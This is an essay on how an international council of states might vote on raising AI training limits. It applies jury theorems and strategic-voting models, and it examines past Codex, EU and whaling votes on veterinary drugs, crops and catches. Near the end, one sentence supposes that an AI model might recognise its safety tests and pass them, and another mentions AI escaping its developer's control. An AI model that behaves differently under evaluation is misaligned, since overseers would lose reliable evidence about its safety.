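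In a very large electorate, a vote can find the truth even when voters' preferences conflict. *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1997) analyses elections in which voters have different preferences but an unknown fact matters to all of them. As the electorate grows, the share of voters whose choice depends on their private information falls towards zero. The outcome is still the one that voters would have chosen if they had all known everything, because enough of them respond to evidence to decide the result. If one per cent of a million voters do so, that is ten thousand people, but in a vote among fifteen states such a small share would not amount to even one state.

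The winning margin in such an election is not very informative. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that the winner's share is very likely to be close to whatever percentage the rule requires. They also find that elections generally fail to use all the information when voters are unsure how preferences are distributed. A 55% yes vote might then reflect good evidence, or more supporters than anyone expected. The council would usually face this uncertainty, because no government knows exactly how much the others stand to gain.

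Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, reaches a more pessimistic result for voters who agree in some cases and disagree in others. Applied to the council, the model has three ranges of safety. Every state wants to approve a very safe system and refuse a very dangerous one. In the middle range, half the states on average want approval because of their national interests, the rest want refusal, and no state knows which side another is on.

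If the middle range covers at least a third of the possible cases, states in equilibrium ignore their signals and vote according to their interests. The result then depends on which states sit on the council. Even when a system is so dangerous that all fifteen members would refuse it if they knew the truth, the council approves it half the time.

Even a small middle range can keep states from following their signals. By Odora's formula, fifteen states can all rationally follow their signals only if the range covers less than about 6% of cases. In very large electorates, any disagreement prevents this, and votes depend almost entirely on interests. Odora assumes that both sides behave in mirror-image ways and that nobody talks before voting, so his result may not hold for a council that deliberates.

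Odora's voters have broadly similar preferences to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's, so the contrast probably comes from the voters between the extremes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's electorate has preferences spread over a continuum, so some voters are always close to indifferent and will follow the evidence. Odora's has only two types of voter, with nobody in between. A council should therefore do better if it contains several nearly neutral states, even if they are no more competent than the rest.

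*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) studies a mixture much like the one in the table, with voters who always accept, voters who always reject, and voters whose choice depends on the facts. It shows that a large electorate will almost certainly reach the *informed majority decision*, the one that enough voters would support if they knew the truth, if no group of voters could gain noticeably by changing strategy together. This result requires that neither committed camp is large enough to decide the vote alone and that everyone knows how large the camps are.

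In one example, there are three voters. One always accepts, one always rejects, and the third follows a signal. The first two votes cancel, so the third voter's signal alone decides the outcome. If all three followed their signals, the decision would be right more often, and the first two voters would lose nothing because acceptance would be just as likely overall.

A council could strike the same bargain. Suppose four states are committed to each side and the other seven follow their signals with a competence of 0.7. A simple majority is then right 87% of the time. If the eight committed states agreed to follow their signals too, the majority would be right 95% of the time, and the overall chance of approval would remain 50%. With the payoffs used above, all fifteen would gain, since more of the approvals would be for safe systems. But signals are private, so a government that wants refusal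 can vote no and claim that its scientists were worried.

Prospects are worse when one camp wants approval in exactly the cases where the other wants refusal. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) uses the example of a housing tax that might raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax only if it raises rents, and tenants only if it lowers them, but nobody knows its effect. A simple majority vote reliably gives the larger camp what it would want if it knew the effect, but only when that camp's share of the voters is above a threshold. Below the threshold, no way of voting is stable, because some group of voters can always gain by changing their votes together. A better procedure can lower the threshold in some cases, but under mild assumptions no procedure works once the larger camp's share falls below a certain point.

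A bare majority may not be enough. Suppose the tax would raise rents and 70% of the landlords have signals indicating this. If the tenants all vote no, the tax passes only if landlords make up more than about 71% of the voters. Governments face the same kind of conflict if each is really asking whether a higher limit would widen or narrow the leader's advantage. A vote about catastrophe doesn't create this conflict, because nobody gains from losing control of a superhuman system.

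Much also depends on how well the smaller camp can organise. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, examine the same conflict when only groups up to a certain size can coordinate. If that size is below a threshold, a stable outcome exists that favours the informed majority, even when the two camps are nearly equal. More accurate signals raise the threshold. These results are for large electorates, though, and fifteen delegations that meet in one building can coordinate easily.

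### What an interest vote does well

National interest can be a legitimate reason for a vote, rather than a bias in a government's estimate of safety. A government that expects a higher limit to put many of its citizens out of work has a proper reason to vote no, and the council could not have learned about that harm from any safety test.

In 1986, Nicholas Miller proved a counterpart to Condorcet's theorem for votes of this kind. *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* (Miller, 1996) restates it, defining a "correct" vote as the one a voter would cast if fully informed about its own interests. Voters can be wrong about those interests, but if both camps are equally competent and better than chance, the larger camp will probably win. Once the electorate is big enough, the larger camp wins more often than the average voter is right, and its chance of winning approaches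 certainty as the electorate grows.

A group of fifteen states may be too small for the larger camp to prevail reliably. If approval is in the interest of nine states and against the interest of six, and each judges its own interest correctly 70% of the time, the nine prevail only 64% of the time. With a split of twelve to three, the larger camp prevails 85% of the time. Governments have long practice in working out what a rule will do to their industries, and if each were right 90% of the time, the larger camp would prevail in 86% of votes even with the nine-to-six split.

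A well-informed minority can defeat a poorly informed majority. Miller's condition compares how far each camp's competence exceeds one half. Suppose the nine states judge their interests correctly 60% of the time and the six 80% of the time. The six beat chance by 30 percentage points and the nine by 10. That threefold advantage outweighs the nine's having one and a half times as many votes, so the minority should expect to win. This could easily happen on a council where rich countries have large AI ministries and poor ones have a few officials. Even a correct result would only reflect what most governments want, and nine governments may represent a small share of the world's people.

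National interests also matter because no police force can make a government obey a council, so compliance depends on consent. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models members who decide repeatedly whether to take a joint action that works only if everyone takes part. In the model, a member that loses a vote complies only if the future benefits of cooperation exceed what it would gain by defecting now.

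In their two-country example, each country gets a benefit of 1 from the action, but carrying it out takes 0.5 from a willing country and 1.2 from an unwilling one. Suppose each country is equally likely to be willing or unwilling, independently of the other, and both act whenever at least one is willing. An unwilling country that complies loses 0.2 today but gains 0.2 on average from each later decision. It will comply if it values each decision at least half as much as the one before. For less patient governments, the best rule is unanimity, because no country then has to act against its own interest.

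In this model, a quota between majority and unanimity does not improve compliance, because a country that has lost a vote is equally tempted to defect whatever the quota was. Maggi and Morelli also find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to want the same things, and that an organisation may do best to decide sensitive issues unanimously and technical ones by majority. The draft treaty behind the fifteen-state council apparently treats the training limit as technical, although few decisions could have higher stakes.

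The model has to be adjusted somewhat for AI, because the joint action here is restraint. A state that opposed approval doesn't have to do anything if it is outvoted, but a state that wanted approval must hold its own companies back if the proposal fails, so it is the one that will be tempted to defect. Requiring unanimity for approval reassures cautious governments but does nothing to keep an ambitious one in the treaty. The council most needs the consent of the countries that could train at the higher limit on their own. This is a good reason to give the United States and China seats, whatever the quality of their evidence.

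States seem to insist on consent when security is at stake. *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026), a rough research note for the group Forethought, cites Blake and Payton's finding that smaller organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to use unanimity. It also describes a compromise used by the International Seabed Authority, whose council is divided into chambers. Some council decisions require two-thirds of all members and a majority in each chamber. A similar rule could protect AI importers as a group without giving each one a veto, but it would also make national interest an official part of the vote.

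### Trading votes and paying for them

A state that expects approval to ruin its main industry has one vote, the same as a state that is mildly in favour. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argue that both can gain from a trade. The threatened state promises its vote on another matter, and in return the mild supporter votes no on this one. Such trades change the result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, so they give such a minority some protection.

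Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with a township of a hundred farmers who share the cost of repairing local roads. Only four or five farmers depend on each road. If they vote on each repair separately and make no deals, the rest vote against it, and no road is ever repaired. If they trade votes, the roads get repaired, but each deal needs only 51 supporters, who pass part of the cost to the other 49. As a result, the township spends more on its roads than even the farmers who live along them would think worthwhile.

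Trades can also leave everyone worse off. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) describes an example by Riker and Brams with three voters and six proposals. Without trades, all six proposals pass and each voter has a total gain of 2. Two voters then agree to defeat a pair of proposals, each giving up one it mildly likes to stop one it strongly dislikes. Both gain 2, but the third voter loses 6. If the other two pairs of voters make similar deals, all six proposals fail and every voter's total gain falls to zero.

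Casella and Macé conclude from theory and laboratory experiments that neither vote trading nor markets for votes reliably improve on ordinary voting. They find more promise in letting voters save votes from one decision and use them on another, without trading with each other. That could work well for a series of decisions about gains, but on the adequacy question it would give extra votes to the governments that cared most, even if they knew no more than the others.

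Payments are more flexible than votes. Suppose nine states would each gain 2 from a higher limit, six would each lose 1, and approval requires eleven votes. The proposal fails, although the total gains exceed the losses by 12. If each of the nine pays 1 into a fund and the fund gives each of the six 1.5, all fifteen are better off with approval and should vote for it. This works because approval creates a surplus to share. Buchanan and Tullock point out in *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality* that no side payment can make everybody better off when a group only has a fixed sum to divide.

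A payment can change a state's vote, but it can't make an inadequately aligned system safe. Take a neutral state with B = 1, L = 9 and an "unsafe" signal, on a council that decides by simple majority and whose other fourteen members follow their signals. If the state's vote decides the result, voting yes leaves it worse off by 6 on average. But its vote decides the result only about 6% of the time, so a payment of 0.4 is enough to buy a yes vote. A government or company that wanted approval could buy several votes for much less than the harm those votes might do.

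If three votes are bought and the other twelve states follow their signals, the council approves 28% of unsafe proposals under simple majority, instead of 5%. If approval requires 11 votes, the rate rises from 0.07% to about 1%. The three states may have had good evidence of danger that the council never hears. In the dispute over gains, a paid yes vote accurately shows that the state is now better off with approval, but in a safety vote it falsely appears to be a "safe" signal.

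But not every payment corrupts the estimate. A state that loses 2 from approval has a threshold of 1.1, so it ignores all evidence. If the treaty promises it 2 whenever the council approves, a returns to zero and the threshold falls to 0.9, which gives the state a reason to consider safety again. A payment of 9 would raise a to 7 and produce a committed yes vote. Compensation therefore helps when it cancels a national loss but does harm when it far exceeds that loss. It should also depend on the council's decision, not on the recipient's vote, because paying for the vote rewards a yes even when the evidence is bad.

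Compensating a state is difficult because only that state knows how much it would lose. Maggi and Morelli note that members who favour an action may vote against it in the hope of compensation, and that members who promise to pay may later refuse. On the AI council, a government with a "safe" signal could vote no to raise its price, and the others might mistake that for evidence of danger. The parties could reduce these risks by fixing compensation in the treaty, using figures that governments can't easily manipulate, such as past exports or employment. They could also have the likely winners pay into a fund before anyone tests the system.

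## What past international safety votes show

No council has voted on whether AI is safe enough, but states have voted for decades on whether drugs, crops and catches of wild animals are, usually after advice from an expert body. These votes offer a rough test of whether states vote on the evidence or for national advantage. Votes based on the evidence should change when the evidence changes, while votes for national advantage should be predictable from states' trade and alliances before the evidence is in.

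The test can mislead because a cautious government and a self-interested one can cast the same votes. Suppose two governments would each gain 1 from approving a safe product. The first has no national interest in the matter and would lose 99 from approving an unsafe one, so it approves only if the probability that the product is safe is at least 99/100, or 0.99. The second would lose only 9 from approving an unsafe product, but its own industry loses 0.9 whenever the product is approved, so its threshold is (9 + 0.9)/(9 + 1), which is also 0.99. The two governments would vote differently only on a product that doesn't affect the second state's industry, where that state's threshold drops to 0.9. It therefore helps to know when a state took its position, and whether it accepts the expert findings it is voting against.

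### The ractopamine vote

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies (FAO and WHO) created in 1963, sets international food standards. For veterinary drugs it relies on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists who recommend how much of a drug may remain in meat. Draft limits pass through eight steps. Members try to adopt them by consensus. If that fails, they can adopt them by a simple majority of the votes cast.

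Codex's ractopamine limits aren't binding, but the World Trade Organization recognises Codex standards. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that this makes it easier for an exporter to challenge a country that rejects meat within the limits.

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. JECFA assessed it in 2004 and set an acceptable daily intake of up to one microgram per kilogram of body weight, which it confirmed in 2006. An acceptable daily intake is the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. In 2010 JECFA examined new residue studies from China and estimated that people would take in about half the acceptable amount. These details come from the official record of the Commission's 2011 session, which the University of Reading (2011) reproduced.

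The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published a critical review of JECFA's work in 2009. The EU concluded from it that there were too few data to set limits or to rule out a risk to health. JECFA's secretariat replied that EFSA had reviewed the published evaluation, not the raw data. China was concerned about residues its experiments had found in pig lungs, which many Chinese people eat and which the proposed limits did not cover. JECFA answered that people generally eat lung in place of other meat and that the estimated intake gave no cause for concern.

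By the 2011 session, an informal group of eleven members, including the United States, the EU and China, had met several times without finding a compromise. The United States called for a vote. Codex rules allow a vote only after members have made every effort to reach consensus, so the delegations argued about whether they had. According to the session record, a middle group was ready to adopt the limits in substance but thought a vote would damage the Commission's credibility. The chair decided that members would vote on whether to hold a vote on the limits, but they first had to vote on whether that procedural ballot should be secret.

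In 2012 Ghana asked for a vote on adoption, and the EU asked for it to be secret. The table combines the 2011 tallies from a note in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) with tallies from the American delegation's report, USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012).

| Question | Year | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the next vote be secret? | 2011 | 64 | 54 |
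| Should the Commission vote on adoption at this session? | 2011 | 59 | 68 |
| Should the votes be secret? | 2012 | 92 | 41 |
| Should the Commission vote on adoption? | 2012 | 68 | 64 |
| Should it adopt the limits? | 2012 | 69 | 67 |

Seven members abstained on the last question, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

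If the 136 votes had been independent, each with a 0.7 chance of being right, a margin of two would have meant a 0.84 probability that the limits were safe, the same as a six-to-four vote on a small council. But the delegations had far fewer than 136 sources of evidence. Supporters relied on JECFA. The EU, which in 2011 cast 27 votes, one for each member state, relied on EFSA's review of JECFA. China had its own residue studies, which JECFA had already examined. The vote mostly measured how many governments trusted each of two readings of the same data.

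The result also changed without any new assessment. In 2011 the members decided by a margin of nine votes not to vote on adoption, and in 2012 they decided by a margin of four to go ahead. JECFA's latest assessment predated both decisions, and the American delegates noted "no substantive changes in positions" in the 2012 debate. After another year without agreement, the middle camp may have concluded that members had tried hard enough to reach one, or different countries may have attended. Both ballots were secret, so nobody can tell from the tallies. By 2012, though, the vote on whether to proceed split the members almost exactly as the vote on the limits did, which suggests that most delegations based their procedural vote on which side it would help.

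### What each side said, and when

The American delegation reported that JECFA's evaluations had resolved the scientific issues, apart from a limit for lung tissue, and that the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns. The EU said that safety concerns remained. In 2007, however, the European delegation told the responsible Codex committee that it could not support the limits because European law did not allow drugs of this class for growth promotion, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012). The EU raised its scientific objection only later, after EFSA's review. The institute represents the United States in Taiwan and was arguing the American side, but it quotes the committee's official report.

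Anyone who knew European law in 2007 could have predicted the European votes of 2011 and 2012, but that doesn't prove the EU was protecting its farmers. The law dated from 1996, three years before the United States first approved ractopamine, and its preamble refers to widespread illegal use of such drugs and the danger their misuse poses to human health. A government may honestly decide to refuse a whole class of drugs because it doubts that farmers will follow the instructions. JECFA does not assess that risk, because it assumes when setting limits that farmers use a drug as directed.

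A ban of this kind also creates a trade interest that may not have existed before. Once European farmers cannot legally use the drug, imports from farmers who do will undercut them, so they have a reason to defend the ban regardless of the scientific evidence. After a few years, even the officials responsible might find it hard to tell how much of their position still came from caution.

Each side accused the other of putting something else before science. Food Safety News quoted Michael Hansen of Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, as saying that "trade concerns are trumping science". A veterinarian for the American cattle industry said in a press release that the Commission had decided on "facts rather than politics". In USDA's *Statement from Agriculture Secretary Vilsack on the Codex Alimentarius Commission's Adoption* (2012), Tom Vilsack both praised the role of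 science in setting standards and said that exporters would benefit. China's delegation had argued in 2011 that China and the EU together produced 70% of the world's pork, and that a standard without their support would lack credibility. That is a good argument in a negotiation, but it doesn't help determine whether the residues are harmful.

### How votes compare with national rules

The votes do not fit a simple theory of interest, in which countries that permitted ractopamine would vote for the limits and countries that banned it would vote against them. In 2011, 27 countries permitted ractopamine residues in home-produced or imported meat, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012). Unless that number grew quickly, at least 42 of the 69 votes for adopting the limits in 2012 came from countries that did not permit residues. Japan did permit them, but it did not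 side with the United States on secrecy in 2011.

Some of the 42 may simply have trusted JECFA. At the 2011 session, supporters pointed out that many countries base their own laws on Codex standards, and a government without the laboratories to assess a drug has few other sources to rely on. Others may have wanted good relations with meat exporters. Leprêtre (2024) describes other motives at the 2023 session, which debated a similar drug. Some developing countries did not permit the drug but wanted a limit so that they could check imported meat, and others thought a limit might let them use it for their own production or exports.

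Because the ballot was secret, researchers can't check whether pork exporters, aid recipients or countries with strong food agencies voted differently from the rest. They have only the totals, so the most they can do is count how many votes a theory leaves unexplained.

### Zilpaterol: agreement on the science, but not on the vote

In the next dispute, safety was much easier to separate from the other issues. Zilpaterol is a growth promoter for cattle, of the same class as ractopamine. In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to assess it. They argued that an assessment would waste time and money because they would block consensus on any limits. The American delegates objected that nobody should judge a drug before its risk assessment, and the Commission, on the advice of FAO's lawyers, put zilpaterol on JECFA's list. Official records are unlikely to contain a clearer example of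 a position taken before the evidence, since the EU itself announced how it would act.

JECFA then recommended limits for muscle, liver and kidney, based on the smallest doses that affected people's nervous systems. The European Commission asked EFSA to review the work. EFSA's *Review of proposed MRLs, safety evaluation of products obtained from animals treated* called JECFA's approach "comprehensible", a much milder verdict than EFSA had given on ractopamine. It also found signs of higher mortality and faster heart rates in treated cattle, but could not clearly link these to the recommended doses.

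Europe was no more willing to accept limits for zilpaterol than for ractopamine, though it should have been if EFSA's doubts had been the reason for its votes on ractopamine. The zilpaterol limits failed to advance in 2021, according to USDA (2021). Before the 2022 session the chair, Steve Wearne, set out the voting rules in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Conduct of discussions at CAC45* (2022). A simple majority could advance the limits to the fifth step, but skipping the next two steps to adopt them at once was a change of procedure and needed two-thirds. Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China* reports that 87 members voted to advance the limits and 84 voted to skip the steps, three short of the number required. Thailand said it could not vote for the limits because its own law prohibited the drug.

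In 2023 Wearne put the scientific question first. His team had consulted about ninety members and found no new concerns about JECFA's assessment. The Commission then reconfirmed that the assessment was a robust basis for the limits. Thailand did not object to the assessment but worried about people who eat other kinds of offal. The members still split over the limits, voting 86 to 51 to advance them to the last step and 88 to 49 to adopt them, with eleven abstentions each time, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023).

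36% of the votes went against limits whose scientific basis the Commission had just accepted. The report names the EU and sixteen other members as opponents of final adoption. Counting one vote for each EU state, they could account for 43 of the 49 no votes. During the debate, Britain proposed a footnote saying that trade in meat from treated cattle should take place only by mutual agreement, which shows what some of the opponents wanted. China and Thailand were interested, presumably because the footnote would have protected their right to refuse imports. The United States and many others rejected it.

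The 49 may have been honest. Codex allows members to consider some factors besides science, and a delegate may object to a growth promoter because of animal welfare or because consumers dislike it. The question "should Codex adopt these limits?" covers such objections as well as the science, just as "should the council raise the training limit?" would. Asking separately about the assessment showed that members mostly agreed about the facts. But opponents could accept the science and still vote no. If the Commission had been bound to adopt any limit whose scientific basis it accepted, some of them would probably have found fault with JECFA's work.

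### Beef hormones in 1995, and a milk hormone left undecided

An earlier Codex dispute left a record of how each country voted. In July 1995 the Commission considered limits for five growth hormones in beef. JECFA had assessed the hormones in the 1980s, and a European Community ban on hormonal growth promoters had been in force since 1988. Spain, speaking for the EU, moved to adjourn the debate. Supporters wanted to wait for the results of a scientific conference that the Europeans were organising for later that year. The motion failed by 28 votes to 31, with five abstentions. At the request of the United States, the members then voted in secret and adopted the limits by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions.

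All fourteen EU states in the roll call in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report voted to adjourn. If the 28 yes votes had fallen at random among the 59 countries voting yes or no, the chance of this would have been about three in a million. The other 45 countries voted 31 to 14 against adjourning. Such statistics can show that the EU states acted together, but not why. They shared a market and a ban on hormones in meat, and probably also advisers and a public that disliked the hormones.

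Some countries' positions changed over time. China voted against adjournment in 1995, as the United States did, but later became one of the main opponents of ractopamine. The drugs were different, so China may have judged each on its merits, or its interests as a pork producer may have mattered more the second time. Hungary also voted against adjournment in 1995, but by 2011 it had joined the EU, which cast Hungary's vote together with those of the other 26 members. Joining the EU was enough to change Hungary's vote, regardless of what its scientists thought.

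Attitudes to secret ballots also changed. In 1995 the United States asked for one, and the European observer complained that it contradicted the Commission's promise of transparency, but in 2012 the EU asked for a secret ballot itself.

In 1997 Codex members voted by 38 to 21, with 13 abstentions, to postpone considering limits for bovine somatotropin, a synthetic hormone that makes cows produce more milk. The limits had been waiting at the last step since 1995, and the members did not vote on adopting them. In 2012 the Commission asked JECFA for an updated review, its third assessment of the hormone. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reports that the Commission again left the limits where they were after a long debate in 2015. The stalemate continued despite the new evidence, in part because opponents had also objected to the hormone's effects on animals,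 which JECFA's advice on food safety could not settle.

These disputes are exceptions. At its 2023 session, the Commission adopted everything except the zilpaterol limits by consensus, including 426 limits for pesticide residues, though some members recorded reservations. States seem quite willing to follow expert advice when little else is at stake, but a decision on frontier AI training would be more like the disputed ones.

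### Crops and whales

European votes on genetically modified crops show how far states can differ after reading the same advice. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses each crop and the European Commission proposes a decision. To accept or reject it, the member states need a *qualified majority*, which takes into account both the number of states and their populations. For years they have usually had no such majority either way, which leaves the decision to the Commission. In February 2014, ministers voted on whether farmers could grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507, which had received favourable opinions from EFSA. Nineteen states opposed it, five supported it and four abstained. Under the weighted voting then in force, the nineteen did not have enough votes to reject the proposal.

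All 28 governments received the same EFSA opinion, so their disagreement must have come from their other evidence, their risk thresholds, or their domestic politics and farming interests. We could use a record of such votes to identify governments that always vote the same way. But EFSA's opinions on these crops have nearly always been favourable, so we couldn't learn from the record whether a government that always votes yes would heed a warning.

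The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change catch limits. In 1982 it adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, although its Scientific Committee had not recommended a blanket ban. By the early 1990s the committee had agreed on a method for setting cautious catch limits, but the Commission kept the moratorium, and the committee's chairman resigned in protest in 1993. In 2006 members who wanted whaling to resume passed a declaration saying so by 33 votes to 32, far short of the three-quarters needed to lift the ban.

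Several small states that voted with Japan had received Japanese development aid, and critics have long accused Japan of buying votes. A correlation between aid and votes can't establish this, because Japan might give aid to governments that already agree with it. Tracking the same countries over time would provide better evidence. If a country's votes change soon after its aid rises, while similar countries without new aid vote as before, vote buying becomes more plausible. Even then, a change of government could explain both the aid and the new votes. And if a country that receives aid votes as its own scientists advise, researchers can't tell from the data whether the aid made any difference.

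### How far this carries over to AI

A country that lost a Codex vote could keep its own rules. Hansard (1995) records a British minister telling parliament in October 1995 that the hormone limits did not bind members. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that in October 2012 EU ministers deplored the ractopamine vote and restated their ban on imports of treated meat. The losers gave up some bargaining power in trade disputes, but their citizens did not have to eat the meat. A government that loses a vote on frontier training has no such protection, because import bans can't stop an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

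This gives every government on an AI council a stronger reason to care about the evidence than most Codex members had, but it would do little to persuade states that approval would hurt whether or not the AI is safe. If a third of a fifteen-state council refused for reasons unrelated to safety, as about a third of the voters did on zilpaterol, only ten votes would remain, one short of a quota of eleven.

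The council would also have weaker evidence than JECFA, which had studies of people and animals, an established method for setting safe doses, and decades of practice. Even so, 67 states voted against JECFA's advice on ractopamine. A government that wants a particular answer on alignment could probably find respected scientists who already believe it. That would make it hard for the council to do what Codex did in 2023, when members agreed on the science and so showed that their remaining dispute was about something else.

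The Codex votes on growth promoters are also one-sided, because JECFA had cleared every one of these drugs. Some states opposed drugs that experts considered safe, while a government that followed the experts and one that only wanted to export beef would both have voted yes. The votes therefore don't show how the exporters would have voted if JECFA had found a danger, which for AI is the situation in which a false approval could happen.

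In 1963 scientists appointed by the International Whaling Commission advised deep cuts in Antarctic catches. The whaling nations kept catching more than the recommended number for several more seasons, although the loss of the whales would ruin their own fleets. A nation that cut its catch would have lost all the income from the whales it spared, while its competitors shared the benefit. A government that expects its rival to train a larger AI model anyway has a similar reason to disregard a safety warning, even one it believes.

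## Getting states to share what they know before they vote

The Codex members voted on assessments they could all read. On an AI council, much of the evidence would be private, and in the discussion so far, a state has mostly revealed its signal only by voting. In practice, the delegations would talk first. If every state told the truth, they would all know all fifteen signals before voting. But a government can say "Our tests found nothing alarming" without proof, and it may say so because it wants others to believe it.

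### A straw poll among states that agree

When states share the same aim, discussion can make up for a badly chosen quota. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (1997) added two features of real trials to the kind of model in which unanimity does so badly. In one version, jurors could communicate a little before voting. In the other, a split jury could lead to a mistrial. For each version, he found conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, and unanimity then does better than any other rule.

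The states communicate through a non-binding straw poll. Each state reports "safe" or "unsafe", the council announces the totals, and the real vote follows. If all the states would agree once they knew every signal, each should report honestly, whatever the quota, because a lie could only move the council away from the decision they all want.

Suppose fifteen states each have a competence of 0.7 and share a threshold of 0.99. If they vote strategically without discussion, they refuse 81% of safe proposals under simple majority and 96% under unanimity. If they first hold an honest straw poll, they all vote yes when at least 11 report "safe" and all vote no otherwise. Under either rule, false refusals then fall to 48% and false approvals are 0.07%, the same rates as with the best quota.

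The thresholds need not be identical. Ten "safe" signals put the probability of adequacy at 0.986 and eleven put it at 0.997, so states with thresholds between those figures would always agree. But a difference of one percentage point can be enough to make a state lie. Suppose everyone knows that one state has a threshold of 0.98, so it wants approval after ten "safe" signals, while the other fourteen want eleven. If its own signal is "unsafe", its report matters only when exactly ten of the others have reported "safe". In that case it prefers approval, so it should lie. The others will expect this and ignore its report, so the council loses one signal.

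### Three states with two attitudes to risk

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) examines whether members share more of what they know when they are unsure of each other's bias. In its example, adapted here to the council, three states start with even odds that the AI is safe, and each has a competence of p, the chance that its signal is correct. A *cautious* state wants approval only if all three signals are "safe", and an *eager* state wants it if at least one is. With p at 0.8, a cautious state's risk threshold lies between 0.8 and about 0.985, and an eager state's between about 0.015 and 0.2.

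Suppose approval must be unanimous, and an eager state holds an "unsafe" signal. It can report "safe" and wait to hear the other two reports before deciding how to vote. If both others report "unsafe", it wants refusal and can secure it by voting no, whatever it reported earlier. If both report "safe" and at least one of them is cautious, an honest report would lead to refusal, so the eager state gets the approval it prefers only by lying. Lying therefore sometimes helps the eager state and never hurts it, however unsure the states are about each other.

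The eager state may still lose, because the others can see its incentive to misreport. Suppose everyone knows that the other two states are cautious, with thresholds of 0.95. If they could trust the eager state's report, the council would approve 51% of safe proposals. Since they can't, they must rely on their own two signals. Two "safe" signals raise the probability of adequacy only to 0.94, so the council rejects every proposal, even when all three states have "safe" signals.

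Under majority rule, a lie carries a risk. Let c be the probability that any given other state is cautious. An eager state with an "unsafe" signal can change the result by reporting "safe" in two situations:

- Both others are cautious and hold "safe" signals. The lie wins an approval that the eager state wants. Given its own signal, the probability of this is c² × p(1 − p).
- Both others are eager and hold "unsafe" signals. They believe the lie and approve a proposal that no state would want if it knew all three signals. The probability of this is (1 − c)² × [p³ + (1 − p)³].

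If the two mistakes are equally bad, honesty pays when the second probability is at least as large as the first. With p at 0.8, this means

0.52(1 − c)² ≥ 0.16c²,

so (1 − c)/c must be at least 0.555, and c can be at most 0.643.

A cautious state with a "safe" signal has the opposite temptation. By reporting "unsafe", it can stop two eager states with "unsafe" signals from approving, but it may also mislead two cautious states with "safe" signals into a refusal that nobody wants. Honest reporting is better for it if 0.52c² ≥ 0.16(1 − c)², so c, the chance that another state is cautious, must be at least 0.357. All three states can therefore report honestly only if each thinks c is between about 0.36 and 0.64. Better evidence widens this range, which is 0.43 to 0.57 at a competence of 0.7 and 0.26 to 0.74 at 0.9.

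Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, members can share all their information under unanimity only if everybody knows that they would always agree about what to do. Whenever full sharing is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under every other quota, but sometimes it is possible under other quotas and not under unanimity.

One of their assumptions is that everyone agrees which way a piece of evidence points. That may not hold for evidence about alignment. One government may find a perfect test record reassuring, while another suspects that the model recognised the tests. The assumption makes sharing easier, so a council whose members disagree about what the evidence means would probably find it even harder to talk honestly.

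### When everyone knows who is ahead

In this example, uncertainty about other members' bias helps keep states honest. An AI council may have little of that uncertainty, because governments can see who has the largest data centres and whose companies sell the leading models. If each state is 90% sure that the others are cautious, an eager state with an "unsafe" signal has a 13% chance of gaining from a lie and a 0.5% chance of losing by it. The state would do better by being honest only if every state's competence were about 0.988, which is far higher than alignment tests could plausibly achieve.

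A country's position in the AI race doesn't determine how it will vote, since a leading country may want either approval or delay. But other governments will often be able to guess its vote from its companies' public lobbying and its officials' speeches.

Many committees ask members to declare their interests before a debate. Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out that this safeguard conflicts with the aim of getting everyone to reveal what they know. If the council has only states' statements to go on, each state can learn from the declarations which others it would benefit from misleading.

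### Evidence that others can check

Both of their conclusions change when members can prove what they know. In *Deliberation with Evidence*, Mathis (2011) adds verifiable evidence to their model and finds that unanimity is then the only rule that always promotes full disclosure. He also finds that uncertainty about members' preferences generally prevents full disclosure in this version of the model.

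The three-state example shows why. Suppose each state can show its test result or keep silent, but cannot forge one. If approval must be unanimous, the others can treat silence as an "unsafe" result. An eager state with a "safe" result will show it, because that can only help win approval. With an "unsafe" result, it gains nothing by keeping silent. A cautious state with a "safe" result can show it without fear, because it can still vote no if the rest of the evidence is bad.

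Majority rule removes that protection. If the cautious state has the only "safe" result and the other two states are eager, showing it would lead them to approve against the cautious state's wishes, so that state would rather stay silent. If the others know it is cautious, its silence suggests a "safe" result, because it would have shown an "unsafe" one. If they don't know its bias, they can't tell whether it is a cautious state hiding a "safe" result or an eager one hiding an "unsafe" result.

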